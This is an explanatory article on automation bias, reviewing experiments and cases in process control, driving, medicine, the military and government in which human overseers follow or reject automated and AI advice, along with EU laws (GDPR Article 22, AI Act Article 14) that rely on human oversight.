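Students with an aid ordered the right first repair for almost all of the 18 faults, compared with 91 per cent for students working by hand. Students with the full aid were the fastest, at 20.9 seconds per fault, while those with the other two aids took about 28 seconds. All three aids gave the same help with the diagnosis, but students with the full aid accepted it sooner. On the hardest faults, they also tended to leave out the adjustments needed to confirm it.

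| Group | Wrong diagnosis on the extra fault |
|---|---|
| By hand | 1 of 14 |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 |
| Advice aid | 7 of 14 |
| Full aid | 5 of 14 |

The differences between the three aids could easily be due to chance. With only 14 people per group, the experiment was too small to detect even a moderate difference.

The aids still helped overall. Of the 19 faults, students with an aid diagnosed about 18.6 correctly on average, and students without one about 17.3. If people follow 43 per cent of wrong diagnoses, an aid that is wrong with probability *p* leaves them with a success rate of 1 − 0.43*p*. This falls to the 91 per cent that students achieved without an aid when *p* is about 0.21. People would probably notice that such an aid was often wrong and follow it less. The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally serious, though a company may buy an aid mainly for the rare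 fault that could destroy the plant.

When the students went back to working by hand, those who had used the full aid were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range than at the start, while the others had improved with practice. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this loss weak, and they found no loss of skill in diagnosis. That makes sense, because the full aid had taken over stabilising the system, but the students had gone on checking diagnoses. The students had used the aid for only two hours, so the experiment offers little evidence about the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared after years of monitoring.

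### Looking without seeing

Skitka concluded that students who followed wrong directives had probably not looked at the gauges. That explanation fits the Berlin logs less well, because 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

The students who caught the aid's error spent much longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who followed the error spent no longer than usual. Someone who noticed a contradiction and decided to trust the aid anyway would probably have hesitated, so it seems that these students didn't notice one. The timing alone can't explain why, since the others may have slowed down because they had already seen that something was wrong.

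In their second experiment, the researchers gave 88 other students the full aid. They stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what she had checked and what she had seen. Eleven students had accepted it:

- six had not opened all the necessary readings
- four had opened them all but could not report correctly what they had seen
- one knew that the readings contradicted the aid, but followed it and couldn't give a clear reason

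Three of the four who reported the readings wrongly said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, when it was far too low. Manzey and colleagues compare this to *inattentional blindness*, in which people look directly at something but fail to see it because their attention is elsewhere. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

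The students' mistaken reports resemble those of the airline pilots who falsely remembered signs of an engine fire. Because the questions came right after the decision, the students had less time than the pilots to reconstruct a memory. A student could still have read the flow correctly and then misremembered it, which a questionnaire can't rule out.

People can therefore make a commission error by not checking the readings, by looking at them without taking them in, or by discounting what they see. Discounting was rare here, but the students had trained on this system and the readings clearly contradicted the aid. A doctor looking at a faint shadow on a scan can more easily decide that the software must be right.

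Logging whether the programmer opens the settings file would therefore detect only a failure to check. If she opens the file every time but scrolls past the line about invoices, she will look diligent in the log.

### Attention and experience

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey proposed that complacency and automation bias are largely the same problem of attention. In their model, a person's tendency to rely on automation depends on both her attitudes and the system, including how reliable and consistent it is. This tendency matters most when other work competes for her attention. She then checks less, or checks without taking in what she sees. Either can lead to omission or commission errors.

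The model also includes a feedback loop. When a person skips a check and nothing bad happens, she has saved effort, so she is more likely to skip the next one. The psychologists Luedtke and Moebus call a similar process *learned carelessness*. If she notices a failure, she becomes less likely to skip checks.

A programmer who checks fewer of an agent's proposals is also less likely to notice its errors. Suppose one in 50 proposals is wrong, and the damage from a bad approval appears only months later. If she properly checks all of the next 100 proposals, she has about a 13 per cent chance of finding no errors. If she checks one in five at random, the chance is about 67 per cent. Finding no errors would then give her a reason to check even less.

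The second Berlin experiment tested both directions of the loop. Half the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. All the students then received either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that the researchers wanted to study.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
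| Earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Experiencing a failure reduced commission errors from nine in 44 to two in 44. It also led students to check more when the aid was right. Those who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92 per cent.

The evidence for the other half of the loop is much weaker. A long run of correct diagnoses did not lead to more errors than a short one, and the students did not significantly reduce their checking as the session went on. Students in the first experiment did open fewer readings over time, but they dropped useful extras and still opened over 90 per cent of the necessary ones. This looks more like learning to check efficiently than growing careless. Carelessness might still develop over months of work, which a laboratory session cannot reproduce.

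An early failure sharply reduced the students' trust in the aid. Their trust recovered slowly as the aid continued to be right, but their checking stayed at nearly the same high level. An employer who surveyed overseers about their trust in a system could therefore misjudge how carefully they were checking it.

### Four stages of automation

The three Berlin aids differ in how far they automate the sequence from finding information to acting on it. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided this sequence into four stages, any of which a designer can automate.

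| Stage | What the coding agent might do | Berlin aids that do this |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | List the largest folders | All three |
| Analysing it | Conclude that nothing uses "cache_old" | All three |
| Selecting an action | Propose deleting the folder | Advice aid and full aid |
| Carrying it out | Delete the folder | Full aid |

The *degree of automation* rises when a machine takes on later stages, or does more of the work within a stage. An agent that names one folder to delete has a higher degree than an otherwise identical agent that suggests five. Some systems can't be ranked, because there is no common unit for comparing extra analysis with extra advice. For instance, one agent might analyse the disk thoroughly and leave the decision to the programmer, while another analyses it superficially and suggests several deletions.

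Unlike Sheridan's ten levels, the four stages also show how much of the evidence comes from the machine. A programmer who makes the final decision may still have relied on the agent to find and interpret the facts.

Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail of a simulated aircraft. One aid showed where the ice was, and another also recommended how to respond. With either aid, pilots made better decisions than they did unaided when the aid was right, and worse ones when it was wrong. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. Pilots followed its bad advice even though they could feel from the aircraft's movements that it was mistaken.

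### What happens as the degree increases

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Manzey and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Because the experiments measured performance in very different ways, the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated a correlation between the rankings. The correlation runs from −1, if every increase in automation lowers the result, to +1, if every increase raises it.

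| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it stops | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally improved routine work but left people less able to cope when it failed. Onnasch and her colleagues call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree has further to fall. The reduction in workload varied too much between experiments to be statistically reliable, and the result for situation awareness only just reached significance. That result also depends partly on counting errors, such as following wrong advice, as signs of lost awareness, so Dekker's objection about circular reasoning applies here too.

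The researchers found the clearest trade-off when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. Across the six experiments that included this change, the correlation was +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for working by hand after a failure. They suggest that people understand a situation better when they have to choose what to do about it.

The figure of −0.90 is less reliable than it seems. Judging by the results listed for each experiment, only two of the six measured the return to manual work, and both came from the Berlin group. One was the comparison of three aids described above, in which students whose aid selected the actions recovered as well as those whose aid only diagnosed the fault. The loss appeared only when the aid also carried out the actions, and it was slight. A rank correlation can be close to −1 even when the differences are small, because it depends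 only on the order of the values.

In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster in a monitoring task when they released the weapon themselves, after the computer had found and identified the target, than when the computer did everything. This result offers some support for leaving the final action to a person.

Researchers also disagree about whether results like these apply outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the criteria for choosing the 18 experiments were reasonable, but doubt that anyone can use experimental data to predict performance in a complex workplace, because complex systems behave in ways that simple ones don't. Johnson (2025) still describes the trade-off as clear. The experiments give designers good reason to expect that people will recover less well when a more capable system fails,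 and to test for this, but they don't justify a rule that automation is safe up to a particular stage.

### False alarms and missed alarms

Many aids only raise alarms, and their two kinds of error, false alarms and missed alarms, affect behaviour differently. The researcher Joachim Meyer distinguished *compliance*, which is responding when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is assuming that all is well when it doesn't. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond late or not at all. Missed alarms reduce reliance, so people spend more time watching for problems themselves.

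A designer usually has to accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, or more misses to get fewer false alarms. Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007), tested this trade-off with student pilots. The pilots did a joystick task similar to flying while an alarm warned them of aircraft on course to pass too close. The basic alarm misjudged 20 of every 80 aircraft in both experiments, with ten false alarms and ten missed conflicts in the first, and 16 false alarms and four missed conflicts in the second.

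The pilots complied less with the alarm that gave more false warnings, but they did better at the joystick task and judged conflicts more accurately when using it. This may have been because they could concentrate on flying with less risk of missing a conflict. The share of silences during which there was a conflict fell from 29 to 18 per cent, while the share of alarms that were false rose only from 22 to 28 per cent.

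Half the aircraft in these experiments posed real conflicts. Real problems are much rarer in most workplaces, so a far larger share of alarms are false. Suppose one event in 1,000 is a real problem, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of real problems but also sounds for 1 per cent of harmless events. It will give about ten false alarms for every true one. Wickens and Colcombe note that in some air traffic control systems well over half of the alarms may be false.

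They also tried an alarm with an intermediate "maybe" level, so that pilots could treat uncertain warnings differently. In the first experiment, this sped up pilots' responses when the joystick task was easy but slowed them when it was hard, and the researchers found no overall benefit.

The coding agent's requests for approval act like a very sensitive alarm. Each harmless request makes the programmer less likely to check the next one (lower compliance), and because she relies on the agent to ask, she is less likely to notice what it does without asking.

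### The death in Tempe

At 9.58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, concluded that the operator had not been watching the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to Fortune (2019), she was watching a video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) also blames Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter their complacency.

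She had been operating the car for only about 19 minutes, according to the NTSB, so Mackworth's half-hour limit can't explain her inattention. She had taken up another activity, which is much easier in a car that steers and brakes itself. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of earlier research, had found that drivers who turn to other activities lose situation awareness. It distinguished highly automated cars from those with adaptive cruise control, which regulates speed but still requires the driver to attend to the road.

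The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could no longer avoid one. Uber's engineers had also programmed the car not to brake hard if braking could only soften an impact, and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber later told investigators that its new software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

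A camera inside the car had filmed the operator looking down, so the investigators did not have to infer her inattention from the crash. They could establish that she wasn't watching the road even during the parts of the trip when nothing went wrong.

Uber put two people in each test car until less than five months before the crash, then cut this to one. Fortune reports that other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two, and that Uber's test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. A second person does not guarantee better monitoring, since Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone. But someone in the next seat would have had a good chance of noticing that the operator was looking at her phone.

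The NTSB found that removing the second operator had made Uber's weak supervision worse. The company could check its operators' behaviour from recordings but rarely did. If it had reviewed the recordings regularly, it could have found operators who used their phones on trips that ended safely, and dealt with the problem before anyone was hurt.

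## People advised by AI in medicine, government and the military, 2012 to 2026

Skitka could count commission errors because her students' instruments were always right. Doctors rarely have such instruments, and many would get a hard case wrong even without a computer's advice. Researchers who study automation bias in medicine therefore have to separate the errors an aid causes from those the doctor would have made anyway.

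### Answers that change from right to wrong

In *Automation bias* (2011), Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt reviewed studies of the problem, focusing on healthcare. In her doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), Goddard expands the review and calls "negative consultations" the clearest measure of the bias. In a negative consultation, a doctor first reaches the right answer alone, then changes to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice. In a positive consultation, the doctor changes from a wrong answer to the right one.

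Counting how often people agree with wrong advice exaggerates its harm, because some of them would have made the same error without it. Goddard combined four experiments in which some people worked with computer output that was wrong or contained errors, and others worked without it. In three, people read electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), and in the fourth, nurses checked drug orders. People with the computer output made the error in 231 of 427 cases (54 per cent), and people without it made the same error in 172 of 407 (42 per cent). The computer output therefore seems to account for only about 12 of the 54 percentage points.

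Comparing two groups shows only the average harm, while asking each doctor for an answer before and after the advice also shows who was misled. Four studies that used the second method found negative consultations, in which a doctor changes a correct answer to a wrong one after advice, in 6 to 11 per cent of cases. In one of these studies, by Friedman and colleagues in 1999, advice corrected a wrong diagnosis in 12 per cent of cases and made a correct one wrong in 6 per cent.

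These rates look low partly because they are shares of all cases, including those where the advice could not have caused an error. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners each worked through 20 prescribing problems with computer advice that was right 70 per cent of the time. The advice improved 13.1 per cent of the 520 decisions and spoiled 5.2 per cent, but it could spoil a decision only when it was wrong and the doctor had been right. If the doctors did equally well on every kind of problem, the chances were roughly as follows.

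| | Right advice, doctor wrong at first | Wrong advice, doctor right at first |
|---|---|---|
| Chances to switch | about 181 | about 79 |
| Switches | 68 | 27 |
| Share | 38% | 34% |

The doctors therefore accepted wrong advice about a third of the time when it could mislead them, and only slightly more often accepted advice that would have corrected them. Goddard also found that they switched at similar rates after right and wrong advice. The advice helped them overall mainly because it was usually right.

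Doctors with more years of experience changed fewer answers. They also made fewer changes from right to wrong, but that difference could have been due to chance. Experience may make doctors harder to influence without making them better at recognising bad advice.

The measure also has a weakness, because a doctor who has already given an answer may defend it, whereas at work she often sees the computer's suggestion before she has formed a view. Designers sometimes use this effect deliberately by making people decide before they see the suggestion.

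### Mammograms with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers showed them a suggested rating for each image and said it came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

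| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled images. The inexperienced radiologists were also more likely to accept a rating that was too high, which could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy patients.

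The inexperienced group's accuracy was 80 per cent with good advice and 20 per cent with bad advice. The researchers acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI, according to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging. The table therefore does not show how much of the difference arose because good advice raised accuracy and how much because bad advice lowered it.

A simple model gives an idea of what is missing. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion in a share *a* of cases and otherwise uses her own judgment, which is right with probability *u*. Then she is right with probability

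*a* + (1 − *a*)*u* when the suggestion is right, and (1 − *a*)*u* when it is wrong.

The difference between the two is *a*. This gives *a* = 0.60 and *u* = 0.49 for the inexperienced group, and *a* = 0.37 and *u* = 0.72 for the very experienced group. With suggestions that were right for 28 of 40 images, the inexperienced group would get 62 per cent right, compared with 49 per cent alone, and the very experienced group would get 71 per cent, compared with 72 per cent alone. The model assumes that all the images were equally hard, which may be false, but it shows that an aid can cause many errors and still help the people it misleads most often.

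*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls the experiment the clearest estimate of the effect but warns against applying its figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, and the run of ten correct suggestions was meant to make it credible.

Another mammography study recorded radiologists' eye movements. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71 to 39 per cent when the AI wrongly indicated no cancer. They also looked at these images less often and for less time. The missed cancers resemble the omission errors made by Skitka's students.

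### Pathologists with ten seconds to decide

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Pathologists make such estimates before genetic tests because a sample with too few tumour cells can give a false negative. Each participant first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with estimates from a working AI model. For half the images in each round, a countdown gave them ten seconds.

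| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. But the researchers also checked whether each estimate fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. The participants moved to the AI's side of this line in 67 of 560 assisted judgments. They went from wrong to right in 29 and from right to wrong in 38, or about 7 per cent of all assisted judgments. By this measure, the AI did slightly more harm than good, which a hospital would miss if it evaluated the AI only by average error.

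Some of the 67 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Such estimates vary a good deal, and someone who answers 24 per cent one week might answer 27 the next. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without AI, so it can't show how many people would have crossed the threshold anyway. The doctors in Goddard's study, by contrast, gave their second answers immediately after seeing the advice.

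There were 19 changes from right to wrong with the countdown and 19 without it. The average error in these cases was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without it, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as more severe automation bias. But the errors varied so much that, with only 19 cases on each side, this difference could easily be chance.

Better evidence comes from how far the participants moved towards the AI. For each image, the researchers calculated

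reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|),

where "own" is the participant's estimate without help. Someone who first answered 20 per cent, saw an AI estimate of 40 and settled on 30 would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without a time limit and 0.54 with one, a difference that is unlikely to be chance. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. From under five years of experience to over 15, the predicted score fell by about 0.18.

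Averaging two independent estimates makes sense when they are equally good, so a score near 0.5 is not by itself evidence of bias. The participants gave less weight to the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, but they still moved towards it.

### Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot

A language model can give a doctor a diagnosis and an argument for it, whereas a pathologist's aid gives her a number. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) set out the plan for a randomised trial of how doctors respond when such advice is wrong. The trial ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025, according to the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

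According to NEJM Clinician, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult advice from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), and about 70 per cent did. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the group whose advice was free of errors.

AI-Rx, a medical newsletter, reports average scores of 73.3 per cent for the group with flawed advice and 84.9 per cent for the other group. It calls this a 14-point reduction, but the averages differ by 11.6 points. The 14-point figure may come from a statistical adjustment.

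The newsletter also reports that the errors affected only three of the six cases. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores on the affected cases by about 23 points. Since the doctors could ignore ChatGPT, the effect on those who read the bad advice could have been larger.

The trial shows that AI training and the freedom to ignore advice did not fully protect these doctors from errors in ChatGPT's advice. Both groups had access to ChatGPT, so the result measures the harm from those errors and doesn't show whether doctors would do better without it. The trial also doesn't show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

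### Cadets and civil servants

Military officers might trust machines too much because they need to act fast, or their training might make them more careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The participants saw aircraft for a few seconds and used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where they could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all AI-advised trials, including those with right advice, and the public in 9.0 per cent. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical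 model gives rates of 8.3 per cent for the cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told it had been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when told testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to the public.

It is hard to say how much of this came from military training. The cadets were much better at the task and got 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds. The public got 52 per cent, about what they would have scored by guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and still found a difference between the groups. However, they surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets had chosen a military career and knew more about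 AI.

Officials may also follow advice selectively. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes three experiments by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc in the Netherlands. Participants chose which of three teachers' contracts not to renew, using a score that predicted how well each teacher would do. In all three experiments, they were no more likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The civil servants in the third experiment followed the algorithm less than the human expert.

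In the second experiment, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Moroccan name for some participants and a Dutch name for the rest. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found that people were more likely to act on the low score when the name was Moroccan, whether the score came from a human or an algorithm. The civil servants did not do this. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities had used a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits, had made officials more alert to the danger.

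Only one experiment found evidence of selective following, and the finding was not replicated among officials. If it does happen at work, a human overseer could add discrimination to a system that had none. An official who accepts low scores for one group but discounts them for another would treat the groups differently even if the scores were fair, and the official's overall rate of agreement with the system would look normal.

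### Rejecting good advice

In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, acted on their own mistaken judgment instead. The passengers could have survived if the crew had relied more on the system.

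Researchers call the tendency to reject useful computer advice *algorithm aversion*. By the calculation above, Goddard's doctors rejected about 62 per cent of the correct advice that would have fixed their mistakes. Rosbach and colleagues observed that their pathologists seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted them, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. People treat human advisers similarly. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved, on average, only about 30 per cent of the way towards someone else's advice.

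In the military comparison, Kahn and colleagues report that the cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that both groups made this error far more often than they followed wrong advice. But both percentages probably include many people who already agreed with the advice. The researchers defined following advice as switching to it, so a cadet who was right, received advice that agreed with her and kept her answer seems to count as having rejected it. The number of trials supports this reading, because it roughly matches the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, not only those in which the advice contradicted the participant.

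Rejecting good advice and following bad advice are separate errors. A doctor who can't tell good advice from bad may make both on the same day, depending on how sure she feels about each patient. Urging her to trust the aid less would lead her to follow less bad advice but reject more good advice, and urging her to trust it more would have the opposite effect.

### When a pair does worse than its better member

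Both errors matter when a person supervises an aid that is usually right. In the earlier notation, *p* is the share of the aid's answers that are wrong, *h* is the share of wrong answers that the person catches, and *f* is the share of right answers that she rejects. If she replaces every wrong answer she catches with the right one, the pair does better than the aid alone only when

*ph* > (1 − *p*)*f*.

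Suppose a person checking an aid's answers wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the right ones. If the aid is wrong 10 per cent of the time, she has to catch more than 45 per cent of its errors to improve on it. If it is wrong 1 per cent of the time, she will make the results worse even if she catches every error. As aids improve, people therefore have to be much more selective about when they overrule them.

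In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The second difference averaged 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider small.

When people did better alone than the AI, working with it improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI did better alone, adding a person worsened its results by 0.54 standard deviations. One likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. This fits Bainbridge's doubts about asking people to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do.

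The loss occurred mainly in tasks where people chose between options. In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the average effect was positive, but there were few such experiments and the gain could have been due to chance.

These results undermine the assumption that adding a person to a good system always makes it safer, but they don't justify removing doctors from a hospital whenever an AI scores higher on average. The experiments mostly counted all errors equally, and a person who makes a few extra small mistakes may be worth having if she prevents a fatal one. Doctors also do things that such experiments leave out, such as noticing that a scan belongs to another patient.

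### Colonoscopy without the AI

A hospital that relies on doctors to catch an AI's errors needs them to keep the skill to do so. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, and AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of how doctors' detection of adenomas without AI changed after four Polish centres introduced such a system.

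They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after, when the doctors were using AI for only some patients. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

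A fall of six percentage points would be serious, because patients whose doctors find fewer adenomas are more likely to develop cancer later. But the study can't show that AI caused the fall, because it didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI or go without it for three months. Other changes during that time could be responsible. The patients may have been healthier in the second period, although the researchers adjusted for some differences. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in that period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired.

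The colonoscopies done *with* AI are another reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of these patients, also less than the 28.4 per cent they had found before the centres had AI. The doctors could have come to depend on the system so much that it no longer made up for their reduced attention, or the patients in the second period could have had fewer adenomas.

Even if the AI was responsible, "loss of skill" may be the wrong description. Three months is a short time for a doctor who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to forget how to recognise an adenoma. The doctor may instead have got used to waiting for the computer to mark one, and searched less thoroughly when it was off. That habit might disappear after a few weeks of unaided work, while a lost skill could require retraining. To tell them apart, researchers would need to follow doctors for longer and record where they look,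 preferably after randomly assigning some to work without AI.

### Advice with no second instrument

Several findings from cockpit studies have reappeared in medicine. Radiologists search less when an aid indicates that nothing is wrong, as Skitka's students did. Experienced people are less prone to automation bias but still show it. Parasuraman and Manzey's attention model fits the eye-movement study well.

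The idea of automation bias fits less well when looking harder wouldn't settle the question. Skitka's students could check the computer by reading a gauge, but a radiologist who doubts an AI's rating has only the same image the AI used. To check the rating, she has to judge the image again herself, and she may be the one who is wrong. Because the AI was probably trained on more mammograms than she has read, she may discount what she sees, which participants in the Berlin experiments rarely did.

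A language model adds a further difficulty because it gives reasons with its answer. Suppose a patient has chest pain and the model wrongly diagnoses a strained muscle. It might explain that the pain began after exercise and gets worse when the patient moves. Both facts are true, so a doctor who checks them against her notes will find that they match. She will feel that she has checked the diagnosis, but she has only confirmed the facts the model selected. The explanation may leave out that the patient took a long flight the week before, which points to a blood clot. To notice the omission, she has to ask what else could cause the pain, which is the work she was hoping to avoid.

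A model's answer can also take almost any form. The errors in Skitka's task were few and well defined, such as a directive to press the wrong button. A model might give the right diagnosis but the wrong dose, or leave one important test out of a list of eight. A doctor can accept part of the advice and reject the rest, so researchers need experts to grade her reasoning and can't rely on counting how often she changes her answer.

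Many people suspect that fluent, confident writing makes automation bias worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. The 2025 trial doesn't test it either, because both groups read advice from the same chatbot. Researchers could test this by giving doctors the same wrong diagnosis, either as a bare label or with a well-written explanation, and comparing how many in each group change a correct answer.

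Doctors can sometimes check the AI's advice with another test, such as a blood test for a clot or a biopsy of a suspicious lump. But these tests cost money, take time and can harm the patient. To apply the checking rule described earlier, a doctor needs to know how often the AI is wrong about patients like hers, which she can't learn from a persuasive explanation.

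## Laws that rely on a human overseer

Several laws allow organisations to use automated systems for serious decisions only if a person takes part. Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing someone a loan, and a loan officer makes the final decision. Lawmakers have had to decide what the officer must do for her involvement to satisfy the law, and what the bank and the software's developer must do to make her involvement useful.

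### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), as adopted in 2016, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

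The word "solely" leaves a loophole. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) points out that, read literally, Article 22 doesn't apply if a human is even nominally involved. The article may therefore encourage organisations to add reviewers who approve everything. To prevent this, European data protection authorities advised in 2018 that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and the British regulator added that rubber-stamping a decision doesn't take it outside Article 22.

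In 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender turned her down, an applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA described its method only in broad terms and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise the applicant could be unable to find out how her score was calculated, because the lender usually doesn't know and SCHUFA wouldn't have to tell her.

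After this ruling, a decision can count as automated even with a loan officer at the end of the process. It depends on how heavily she relies on the score, which is hard to measure. Green notes that European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement with a system as a sign that its decisions are really automated. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the program's recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, which the EDPS says raises doubts about how independent their judgment was.

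A high agreement rate is a reason to investigate, but the rate alone can't distinguish careful reviewers from those who read nothing, as the invented example at the start showed. A bank could also do harm by making its officers disagree more often just to look compliant. If ten of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and officers have to reject 50, they will reject at least 40 that are right.

### The abilities that Article 14 requires

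The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the overseer's position more directly. It applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, which include those used for credit scoring, education and asylum. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops a system, must supply it in a form that people can oversee effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists five things that overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

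- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or bring it safely to a halt, for example with a stop button

The list does not mention enough time or a separate source of evidence, though a court might read both into the general requirement of effective oversight. The Patriot crews in Iraq could have had all five abilities and still had no independent way to identify an aircraft in one minute. (The AI Act doesn't cover military systems.)

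In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier write that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, and that automation bias is the only one it names. They found little in the legislative history to explain the choice. The article's definition fits commission errors better than omission errors, because someone who misses a problem the system did not flag is relying on the absence of a warning rather than on its output. The definition also does not mention people who override a system that is right.

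Knowing about automation bias also does little to protect people from it. The airline pilots in the engine-fire experiment broke a rule they knew, and training only partly protected Skitka's students. Laux and Ruschemeier ask whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias instead of only requiring awareness of it.

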